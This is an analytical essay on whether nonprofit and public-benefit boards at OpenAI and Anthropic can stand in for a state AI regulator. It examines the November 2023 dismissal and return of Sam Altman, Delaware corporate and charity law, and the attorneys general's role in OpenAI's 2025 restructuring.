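# Can a nonprofit board with a public-interest mission substitute for a state regulator of AI?

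## What a state regulator does and what a nonprofit board can do

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, have investors who expect a return. Each also answers in part to a public-interest board, a private body with formal power over a company and a legal duty to serve a public purpose. Such an arrangement is unusual for companies of their size. OpenAI's board of this kind is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees the safety of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors.

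A state regulator is a public authority with legal power to make or enforce binding rules for a whole industry. Aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations all have such regulators. OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in the United States, have public-interest boards, but the country has no dedicated federal AI regulator.

The companies themselves made the argument for boards. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a pure nonprofit. In its founding announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), it promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing. OpenAI wrote that year that it knew of no existing legal structure that balanced its mission with raising such sums, so it designed its own hybrid.

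Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) makes the case more fully. The argument rests on externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over what it does to them, but the general public cannot, so the larger the effects on the public, the less one should expect ordinary corporate governance to protect it. Anthropic thought that AI's externalities might be larger than any before, and that the laws restraining other hazardous industries had "yet to catch up".

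In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) finds that even Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, shares the premise that AI matters too much to society to be steered by corporate incentives alone. Lévesque concludes that all three companies nevertheless choose money when it conflicts with their mission.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the US House floor. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals for a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None of the three is law. The European Union and several US states have AI laws. The Trump administration already practises a form of approval before release, which one of the three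 bills would turn into a statutory licence.

### The two sets of tools

The pending bills would give an AI regulator powers that older regulators have used for decades, though each bill uses a different mix. The most basic is the power to set rules that bind every firm. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would have required model cards (documents that describe a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Licensing goes further because a firm may not sell until the regulator agrees. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act relies more on inspection. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the company's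 own staff, used them.

Regulators can usually also compel documents and testimony, and fine firms that break the rules or lie about them. The strongest power is to order a firm to stop. Hashim and colleagues write that under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the government could also limit how fast a company's models gain in capability.

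An agency with such powers faces procedural limits and delays. It can act only where a statute authorizes it to, it normally has to show that a firm has broken a rule or that a product fails a standard, and the firm can contest the decision in court. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, although the emergency halting orders would be available almost immediately.

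A board works through the company's chain of command. Directors choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust are one step further removed, since each chooses its company's directors and leaves them to run the company. The table compares each of a regulator's tools with the closest equivalent a board has.

| A regulator's tool | The nearest thing a board has |
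|---|---|
| Rules that bind every firm in the industry | Policies for its own company |
| A licence that a firm needs before it may sell | Approval or refusal, where the company's charter or internal rules leave the decision to the board |
| Inspection by officials | Access to the company's records, staff and test results |
| Legal power to compel documents and testimony | Requests to management, with the threat of dismissal behind them |
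| Fines and other penalties | Dismissal of executives and control over their pay |
| An order to stop, which a court will enforce | An instruction to the chief executive, and a new chief executive if the first one refuses |

The board powers in the right-hand column all depend on people's cooperation. If staff refuse to work for a new chief executive, no court will force them to. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned about a week later.

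In exchange, a board has more freedom over when and why it acts. It can meet the same afternoon if a test result is alarming but breaks no law, or if directors no longer believe what an executive tells them, and it need not prove anything to anyone first. An agency could do little in either case. The legal basis for this freedom is old and broad. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the man with power over the foundation's membership could remove his siblings from its board "for any reason or even for no reason at all", as long as the foundation itself came to no harm.

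*The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) also gives several reasons to doubt that an agency would use its tools well. Officials may know far less than the firms they supervise, and the firms may capture them, so that they serve the industry's interests. Companies can move their research abroad, and a government that wants AI for its armed forces may not want to restrain it. A board can address at least two of these problems, because it can learn what the company's own researchers know and it keeps its authority over the company when research moves abroad.

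A board's access to inside information is a limited advantage, because the board learns most things from the managers it oversees. Anthropic's trustees may request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as the company's outside lawyers. The company may refuse on certain grounds, including the confidentiality of customers' information and effort that clearly exceeds any benefit to the Trust. An inspector with statutory powers would seldom have to accept such a refusal.

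### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A board's legal form determines how far it must use its powers for the public. Every form imposes a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully, but the forms differ in whom or what directors and trustees must serve. Loyalty chiefly means that they may not use the position to enrich themselves, and care means that they inform themselves before they decide.

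A nonprofit may make money but may not distribute profits to owners, and it must use its assets for its stated purpose. Its directors owe a duty to that purpose, which the Delaware Supreme Court described in *Oberly* as a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets. The court added that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of decisions that look valid on their face, just as they cannot for a business. A judge is therefore unlikely to intervene when a nonprofit board chooses badly but acts in good faith and within its purpose. Most nonprofit boards also choose their own successors, so they cannot lose an election.

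A nonprofit's purpose is also narrower than the phrase "public interest" suggests. Evelyn Brody points out in *Whose Public?* (2004), a study of how US states enforce charity law, that a nonprofit's founders, funders and board choose the people or cause it serves, not the state. A legislature sets a regulator's purpose and can change it, whereas a charity's purpose comes from its founding documents. A purpose such as "to benefit humanity" leaves the board to work out most of what it means.

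A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must consider more than profit. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both PBCs under the law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate. The Delaware Code's subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The next provision greatly weakens this requirement. Directors owe no duty to any member of the public on account of that benefit, and they satisfy their duty to the company and its stockholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders above a minimum holding may sue over how directors balance these interests.

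A court first applied these provisions to directors' duties on 29 July 2026. Stockholders of a private PBC had sued over a financing that would raise two investors' share of the company from about 25 to nearly 85 per cent. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, report that the judge found that PBC directors must balance interests rather than maximise stockholder value, and dismissed the claims under the lenient test just quoted. The ruling gives directors of an AI company organised as a PBC strong protection against angry investors, whether they hold back a profitable model for safety's sake or release it early after an informed and disinterested discussion.

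The public benefit corporation (PBC) form permits public-minded decisions but does little to compel them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think a company can use the public benefit as a pretext. Anthropic made a milder version of this criticism when explaining why it added the Trust, saying that the form neither makes directors answerable to the public nor gives them a motive to put the public first.

The Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees cheat them. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce it, and Delaware law lets the founding document specify who. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough can enforce the Trust, but the people it exists to protect cannot.

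Nonprofit control of a business is rare in the United States, partly for tax reasons, but common in Denmark, where foundations own many large companies. McDonnell and Rozenshtein summarise the research on foundation-owned companies as mixed but fairly positive. These companies mostly do as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk and more stability, and the more limited evidence on social harm also tends to favour them. These findings count against the view that a board that doesn't answer to shareholders must drift or fail. They are weaker evidence about AI, where the worry is a rare and very large accident under competitive pressure, because a record of steady dividends and decent conduct is little guide to that risk.

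### Why attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose

In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief law officer, is normally the one who sues when a nonprofit's board betrays its purpose. The Supreme Court of California's *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964) gives the reasons. A charity's beneficiaries are an indefinite class, such as the sick or, for OpenAI, humanity, and no single member can speak for the rest. Few people would pay for a lawsuit from which they gained nothing personally. And if anyone could sue, charities would face endless harassment. English law had the Crown's attorney general act for the public, and the American states inherited the arrangement. Section 12598 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts. In Delaware the duty comes from the common law, as a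 Delaware court (2026) restated in April.

*Holt* also shows how the arrangement can fail. Three trustees of a college of osteopathy, a branch of medicine that emphasizes manual treatment, sued the other 23 for turning it into a conventional medical school. The attorney general had declined to act after finding that the change did not harm the public interest. The Supreme Court of California said this was the wrong test, because a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which donors gave them, even if another use would also benefit the public. The court let the three trustees sue on the charity's behalf, noting that an attorney general may never hear of misconduct or may be too busy to pursue it.

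Delaware's attorney general similarly complained in *Oberly* that it was unfair for beneficiaries to depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The judges replied that the law unambiguously gave him the job of protecting them.

Limited budgets constrain how closely state attorneys general can supervise charities. The California Attorney General's 2024 presentation, *Attorney General's Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers*, lists 109,287 registered charities and 78,175 notices of delinquency in two years. Most of the routine work it describes is paperwork about filings and fees. Brody found that few state attorneys general had the money or the inclination for aggressive enforcement, and that some who did intervene had other motives. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, obtained an injunction to stop a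 charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey, a large local employer.

Under charity law, a state attorney general can investigate whether a foundation's directors have enriched themselves or abandoned its purpose. This power does not make the office an AI regulator, because charity law contains no standard for a safe model and does not apply to rival companies that no charity controls.

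### Replacing a regulator, standing in for one, or working beside one

People who praise public-interest boards may be making any of three claims, and evidence that supports one may be far too weak to support another.

The boldest claim is that a good enough board can replace a regulator, so the state need not create one. Hardly anyone defends this openly. Anthropic presents its Trust as a response to laws that lag behind, and Roberto Tallarita, writing in 2024 about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, warned policymakers that relying on the industry to regulate itself could be a "fatal mistake". The claim is still worth answering, because a country that has such boards but never creates a regulator has accepted it in practice.

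A more modest claim is that boards can fill in until a regulator exists. Tallarita comes close to this with the idea of a temporary licence from society, which the companies would have to earn by giving outsiders both the power and the incentive to hold them to their missions. To serve as a stopgap, boards must work under present competition and must not delay the creation of a regulator. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that the greatest risk of these structures may be that they give regulators a false sense of security.

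The third claim, which McDonnell and Rozenshtein favour, is that a board can work beside a regulator. They suggest several ways this might work. Companies with stronger internal governance could have more leeway in designing their safety tests, or face less frequent scrutiny of them. A federal regulator could charter AI developers and revoke the charter of one that behaved unsafely. The government could also appoint one or a few directors, though not a majority. This claim requires the least of the board, which only has to add something the regulator lacks. But it makes no sense to reward a governance structure that does not change behaviour, and in 2024 they considered it still unclear whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures did.

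### Five tests

Judging these claims requires an account of what a regulator is for. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a demanding one. It defines control as identifiable people being able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to make a difference, and being held accountable if they fail to. Warning, auditing and recommending do not count. The paper argues that in AI today, the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with nothing connecting them. Its definition covers the first and fourth of the tests below and part of the second. The third matters because AI companies compete, and the fifth because the risks fall on people who have no part in the decision.

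- Power to stop the company: when the board forbids a release, the model stays unreleased even if investors and staff object.
- Independence from those it restrains: a director who holds a fortune in the company's shares may lose money by voting for delay.
- Reach over rival firms: OpenAI's board can hold back an OpenAI model, but it cannot hold back one of Google's.
- Accountability, the duty to explain decisions to someone who can judge and sanction them: an agency that refuses a licence must defend the refusal in court if the company appeals.
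- Legitimacy, the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept: trustees who chose one another may decide wisely how much danger the public should bear, and the public may still ask who gave them the decision.

An institution can become more independent by becoming less accountable. The OpenAI Foundation and the Trust have much of their independence because ordinary shareholders do not elect their members. As a result, McDonnell and Rozenshtein write, nobody controls the board except the board. An agency head whom a president can dismiss is easier to hold to account but also easier to pressure.

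## OpenAI, November 2023: a nonprofit board dismisses the chief executive

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday, it had agreed to take him back as chief executive, and three of the four directors who had forced him out were losing their seats. The episode is still the best evidence on whether a public-interest board can overrule an AI company's executives and investors.

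### A board that investors could not vote out

OpenAI's founders set up a nonprofit in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI could fulfil that mission without building AGI itself. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder and OpenAI's president, as saying in 2019 that the goal was "to make sure it goes well for the world", not to be the ones to build it. On that reading, the board could let a competitor get ahead, or even close the company, and still be doing its duty.

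In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. Its investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit above that cap would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which every investor and employee saw, gave the duty to the mission and to the nonprofit's charter of principles precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit".

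Venture capital firms that invest in a technology startup usually insist on board seats, which give them a say in hiring and firing the chief executive (Fan and Nguyen 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). OpenAI's investors had no such seats. Even Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023, had no vote.

Bill Gates had no vote at OpenAI, but because the company wanted Microsoft's money, his preferences still helped set its research agenda. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？*, published in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 (2026), retells an early case from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews. Several Microsoft executives had agreed to a first investment, but OpenAI's game-playing programs and cube-solving robotic hand did not impress Gates, who wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions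 about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger successor to their language model GPT-2, hoping to win his approval.

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman (its chair) and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked for the company. The other three were outsiders without equity: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed a fourth vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

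### Five days in November

According to Hao's book, Sutskever told Altman in a video call on the Friday that the board was firing him. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, without an example: Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

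On Saturday, unnamed sources told reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. McCauley later testified that directors were hearing reports that the two men were phoning staff about an "evil coup". Toner said afterwards that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with what she considered an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

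The directors also met the executive team. According to Sutskever's sworn testimony two years later (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it would be consistent. Her reading of the mission was defensible, but it gave employees little reason to side with the board. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but did not think they had arrived.

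That weekend the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

Murati had begun trying to bring Altman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

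Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft. The same day, OpenAI's staff sent the board an open letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated the two men and then resigned itself. They wrote that Microsoft had promised a job to every employee who wanted one. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatories out of 700 employees. A later Bloomberg report, relayed by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), gives more than 700 out of about 770. On either count, more than nine in ten employees signed. Murati, whom the board had chosen to run the company three days earlier, signed first, and Sutskever also signed.

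Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board. Its members were Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their seats at first, though Altman rejoined the board the following March. Microsoft obtained a non-voting seat, which it later gave up.

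### What the directors knew

Much of the evidence about Altman's firing emerged only through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which put most of the participants under oath. A judge dismissed the suit in 2026 after an advisory jury sided with the company, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened when several directors left in quick succession. At the request of the three outside directors, he then wrote a 52-page memo, accusing Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to them, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would stop the discussions if he learned of them.

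Other witnesses supported parts of this. McCauley testified about repeated crises and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also testified that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Altman was asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy and replied "I believe so" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

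In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. She said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2024) that Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board. But Sutskever testified that he thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and had at one point supported asking her to leave.

The directors had tested their evidence very little. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. He also repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, but did not check it with the colleague who had told her. He had accused Altman of lying about a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but conceded under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. The memo named people the board might want to interview, but Sutskever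 knew of no discussion about interviewing them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They found that the old board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

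The affair had a bearing on safety because Murati's most serious allegation concerned a safety review, and directors who cannot believe their chief executive cannot reliably learn whether such reviews take place. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board could not accept a false statement about a safety review even if the model turned out to be safe. He was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove the facts.

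### How a board with full legal power lost

The board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, and it controlled a corporation with contracts, software and a name. Its weakness was that much of the company's value lay in what a few hundred employees knew how to do, and they could resign at any time. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, also voids almost all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

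A mass resignation is normally hard to organise, because people who quit together rarely find work together. Microsoft solved that problem by offering to hire everyone under the same leaders. It also supplied the computing power that OpenAI used to train and run its models, so the researchers would not have had to wait for new data centres. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's technology under the 2019 deal. According to Hao, some members of the team around Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought this access went further than Altman had told them. Microsoft, unlike the board, could therefore accept either outcome.

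OpenAI's dependence on a partner like Microsoft was partly a choice. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyers used the depositions of McCauley and Murati to show that the company's leaders had believed they needed huge outside investment. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, agreed at the trial that commercial products required enormous computing power but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". If she is right, a board loyal to the mission could have accepted a smaller company and needed Microsoft less. By November 2023, however, OpenAI had several hundred employees who had joined a much larger company than that.

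Those employees also had money at stake. Common Dreams described OpenAI at the time as a $90 billion company, and a planned sale of some of the staff's shares depended on a valuation of about that size. The shares would be worth far less if the company lost its leaders and most of its researchers, so Altman's return was the outcome most likely to preserve their value. Joshua Achiam, an employee, later acknowledged at the trial that his stake was worth more than $10 million, and Sutskever put his own at about $5 billion as of November 2025, according to Republic World.

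It is impossible to say how many people signed the letter for the money. The signatories wrote that the board was incompetent and had undermined the mission. Sutskever, whose stake was among the largest, testified that he had not worried about losing it. Loyalty to colleagues, belief in Altman and personal finances were all reasons to sign, so the letter is poor evidence of which mattered most.

The board also ran out of people willing to carry out its instructions. Murati had supplied most of the case against Altman, and her public support for the board might have steadied the staff, but she worked for his return. Toner said in a deposition that Murati had been waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. Shear came from outside, had no following in the company, and had no public explanation to offer its staff.

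By this point, even a director who didn't care whether OpenAI survived had a reason to give in. If the researchers had left, they would have kept building the same systems at Microsoft, under a board with no special duty to humanity. The directors would have kept control of a nearly empty company but lost all influence over the work. Marcus adds in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors' choice to step down rather than let OpenAI dissolve shows that they acted in good faith.

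Nobody tested whether the staff would have left. Signing a letter is easy, and Microsoft would have needed a lot of time and money to take on 700 people and compensate them for the shares they gave up. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted. She was there and may well be right, but she was also defending her own decision.

### Market pressure or a bad board

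Toner and McCauley stood by the dismissal in *The Economist* in May 2024, Business Insider reported. They argued from their experience that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves and therefore need outside regulation. OpenAI had given its board about as much formal authority as a company can, and the directors had no shares to protect. On this argument, if market pressure could defeat that board within a week, it could defeat any other.

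The board's many mistakes weaken this argument. Sutskever said that the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced "in board matters". He had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way" about the removal of a co-founder. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who knew of the decision in advance. The directors had not secured lasting support from her or from Microsoft, and they gave employees no evidence to weigh against the word of a chief executive whom most of them liked.

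The board had a reason for some of its secrecy, since a chief executive who hears of a plan to remove him can lobby directors, warn investors and rally staff. Sutskever feared Altman would do this. But the need for secrecy ended when the board told Altman on Friday. The directors could then have published a detailed account or asked a law firm to examine the evidence while Altman was on leave, but they let the weekend pass without a proper explanation.

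Taylor and Summers rejected their predecessors' account of events in a reply that also appeared in *The Economist*. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024), they cited WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns had not made the dismissal necessary, and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

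Their reply deserves some weight, because the investigators saw far more evidence than the old board had gathered. It is less persuasive about Altman's earlier conduct, because Toner had complained of how he treated the previous board, and a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has strong reason to be candid with the next one. WilmerHale's conclusion that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is also compatible with the view that removal was reasonable, since few boards would wait to dismiss a chief executive until they had no alternative.

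If the dismissal was a mistake, the staff revolt corrected it. But employees had seen almost none of the evidence when they signed the letter, so they would probably have reacted similarly to a justified dismissal. A court can at least review the record before reversing an agency's decision.

The board's mistakes probably explain why the revolt was so fast and so nearly unanimous, but not why a few days of confusion were enough to threaten the company's existence. An airline or a brewery can survive a bungled dismissal. At OpenAI, competition for researchers left the directors no time to repair what they had done. A better-prepared board might have won this dispute, which was about one man's honesty. It would have a harder time blocking a profitable model that staff and investors believed to be safe, because the delay would cost them money and no revelation about the chief executive would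 change their minds.

### Amoral drift

Economists and corporate lawyers use the term "amoral drift" when a company with a social purpose slides towards pure profit even though most people involved care about that purpose. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who introduced the term in 2017, based their argument on takeovers. Suppose a company gives up some profit to avoid polluting a river, and most of its shareholders approve. A bidder who intends to pollute then offers to buy their shares at a higher price. Small shareholders know that their own sale will hardly affect the outcome, so they can take the money without feeling responsible for the river. The bidder gets the company, although a majority might have voted against pollution.

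OpenAI's structure closed off this route because its investors had no control to sell. But the same logic applies fairly well to its employees. One missing signature among 700 would not have saved the board, so an employee who refused to sign risked money and friendships for no visible effect. Even someone who thought the directors might have a point had little reason to refuse. The comparison is imperfect because many employees sincerely believed that the mission needed Altman, so signing involved no compromise for them.

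McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe a similar process across the industry, though they do not use the term. For-profit companies can raise more capital and offer researchers higher pay and the chance to build bigger systems sooner. That chance appeals even to engineers who worry about the risks. A nonprofit has to offer the same things to keep up, and so becomes more like its competitors.

OpenAI seems to have given safety less priority after the crisis. Campbell testified that the new directors had less safety experience than those they replaced, and that the company broke up the teams working on readiness for AGI and on keeping advanced AI under human control. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Campbell had seen the company shift from research to products over several years, and the effort to please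 Gates came before the first Microsoft deal. The crisis may have removed an obstacle to a change that was already under way.

Danish foundations have controlled large companies for decades, which shows that amoral drift is not inevitable. One difference is that a Danish brewer still has its brewery if employees leave for a competitor. This suggests that a public-interest board is weakest where a company's value depends on a few experts who can easily leave, as it does to an extreme degree in AI companies. That dependence may weaken as AI systems take over more of the research. The board would then have more leverage over its staff, but no more over whoever supplies the computing power.

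### Would a state agency have faced the same revolt?

An agency would not have dismissed Altman for misleading his own directors, because that breaks no safety rule. The closest it could have come is ordering OpenAI to hold back GPT-4 Turbo until the company proved that the model had passed its safety review. OpenAI's staff might have been just as angry and could have protested just as much, but Microsoft's job offer would not have helped them, because the agency could have given Microsoft the same order. Researchers could escape the board's authority by changing employers, but they would have had to move abroad to escape an American agency's, and even then the agency could have kept the model off the American market.

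An agency with the power to compel documents could also have obtained better evidence, including the safety board's own records, whereas the directors had one executive's screenshots. The procedure would have taken longer, but the evidence for the order would have been stronger. The agency also wouldn't have needed Murati's support, because officials can enforce an order without running the company.

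Employees can also use their collective power against managers. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, October 2026) reports one such case, based on internal messages. Such pressure might one day stop a reckless release as effectively as it restored Altman. But the employees who apply it have no legal duty to the public, and nobody can require them to apply it.

The pressure on an agency would have come through politics. A company with hundreds of angry employees and Microsoft as its partner has easy access to Congress and the White House, and a president who wanted the model released could have pressured the head of the agency or, depending on the statute, dismissed them. The agency would also have had to recruit experts from the same pool of researchers, on government pay. It could still have lost, but its opponents would have had to persuade elected officials or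 a judge, which takes longer than getting 700 colleagues to sign a letter over a weekend.

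## OpenAI, 2024 to 2026: investors, the restructuring and the attorneys general

OpenAI's investors had no vote in November 2023, when the staff revolt reversed Sam Altman's dismissal. They still had no vote over the next two years, but OpenAI needed tens of billions of dollars more for computing, and some investors changed the company's structure by attaching conditions to their money. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In spring 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

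Much of the pressure on OpenAI concerned its cap on investors' profits. Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign against the restructuring, cited press reports that recent investments depended on OpenAI removing the cap. People who invest in risky technology companies expect to lose money on most of them and to earn it back on the rare one whose value multiplies many times over. A cap limits the large gains they rely on to cover those losses.

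### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI's first plan would have changed much more than the cap on investors' profits. A new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a rich charity with no say over how OpenAI built AI.

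The plan would also have ended the two state attorneys general's oversight of the company, because charity law gives them authority over it only through the nonprofit's control. If the nonprofit had become only a shareholder, they could have checked how it spent its money but not whether the company's directors put humanity first. That would have left enforcement to stockholders, who mostly have a reason to want more profit.

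Not For Private Gain made this argument in an open letter to the attorneys general in April 2025, on behalf of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees. It claimed that a charity's directors have no legal power to approve a deal that clearly threatens the charity's purpose, even if none of them profits from it. The letter also quoted Altman at length. He had told Congress in 2023 that nonprofit control, the profit cap and a majority of independent directors kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked why these safeguards had become obstacles by 2024.

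A second group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, the same month. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But Newsday reported that an advisory commission OpenAI had convened also wanted a nonprofit to stay in control, saying the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern.

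OpenAI gave way in May 2025 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and by Bonta. The claim is plausible, even though officials like to take credit for such changes, because Jennings had opened her review in October 2024 and either office could have gone to court. A lawsuit lasting past December would have put SoftBank's funding at risk, so the investors' deadline, which had pushed OpenAI to restructure, also strengthened the attorneys general in the negotiation.

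The nonprofit kept control, but investors got the cap on their profits removed. The newsletter Obsolete described the final deal as regulators letting OpenAI "kill its profit caps" with some conditions.

### What the attorneys general obtained

The settlement consists of two documents from late October 2025: a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California, and a statement in which Jennings declined to object, subject to listed conditions. The two mostly overlap, but the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is more detailed and assigns disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

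The restructuring separates control from ownership. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N, which carries the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The wording leaves it unclear whether other stockholders can also remove a director, though they could not choose the replacement. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares.

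Ordinary shares determine who gets the money. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company when the deal closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Current and former employees and other investors held 47 per cent, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

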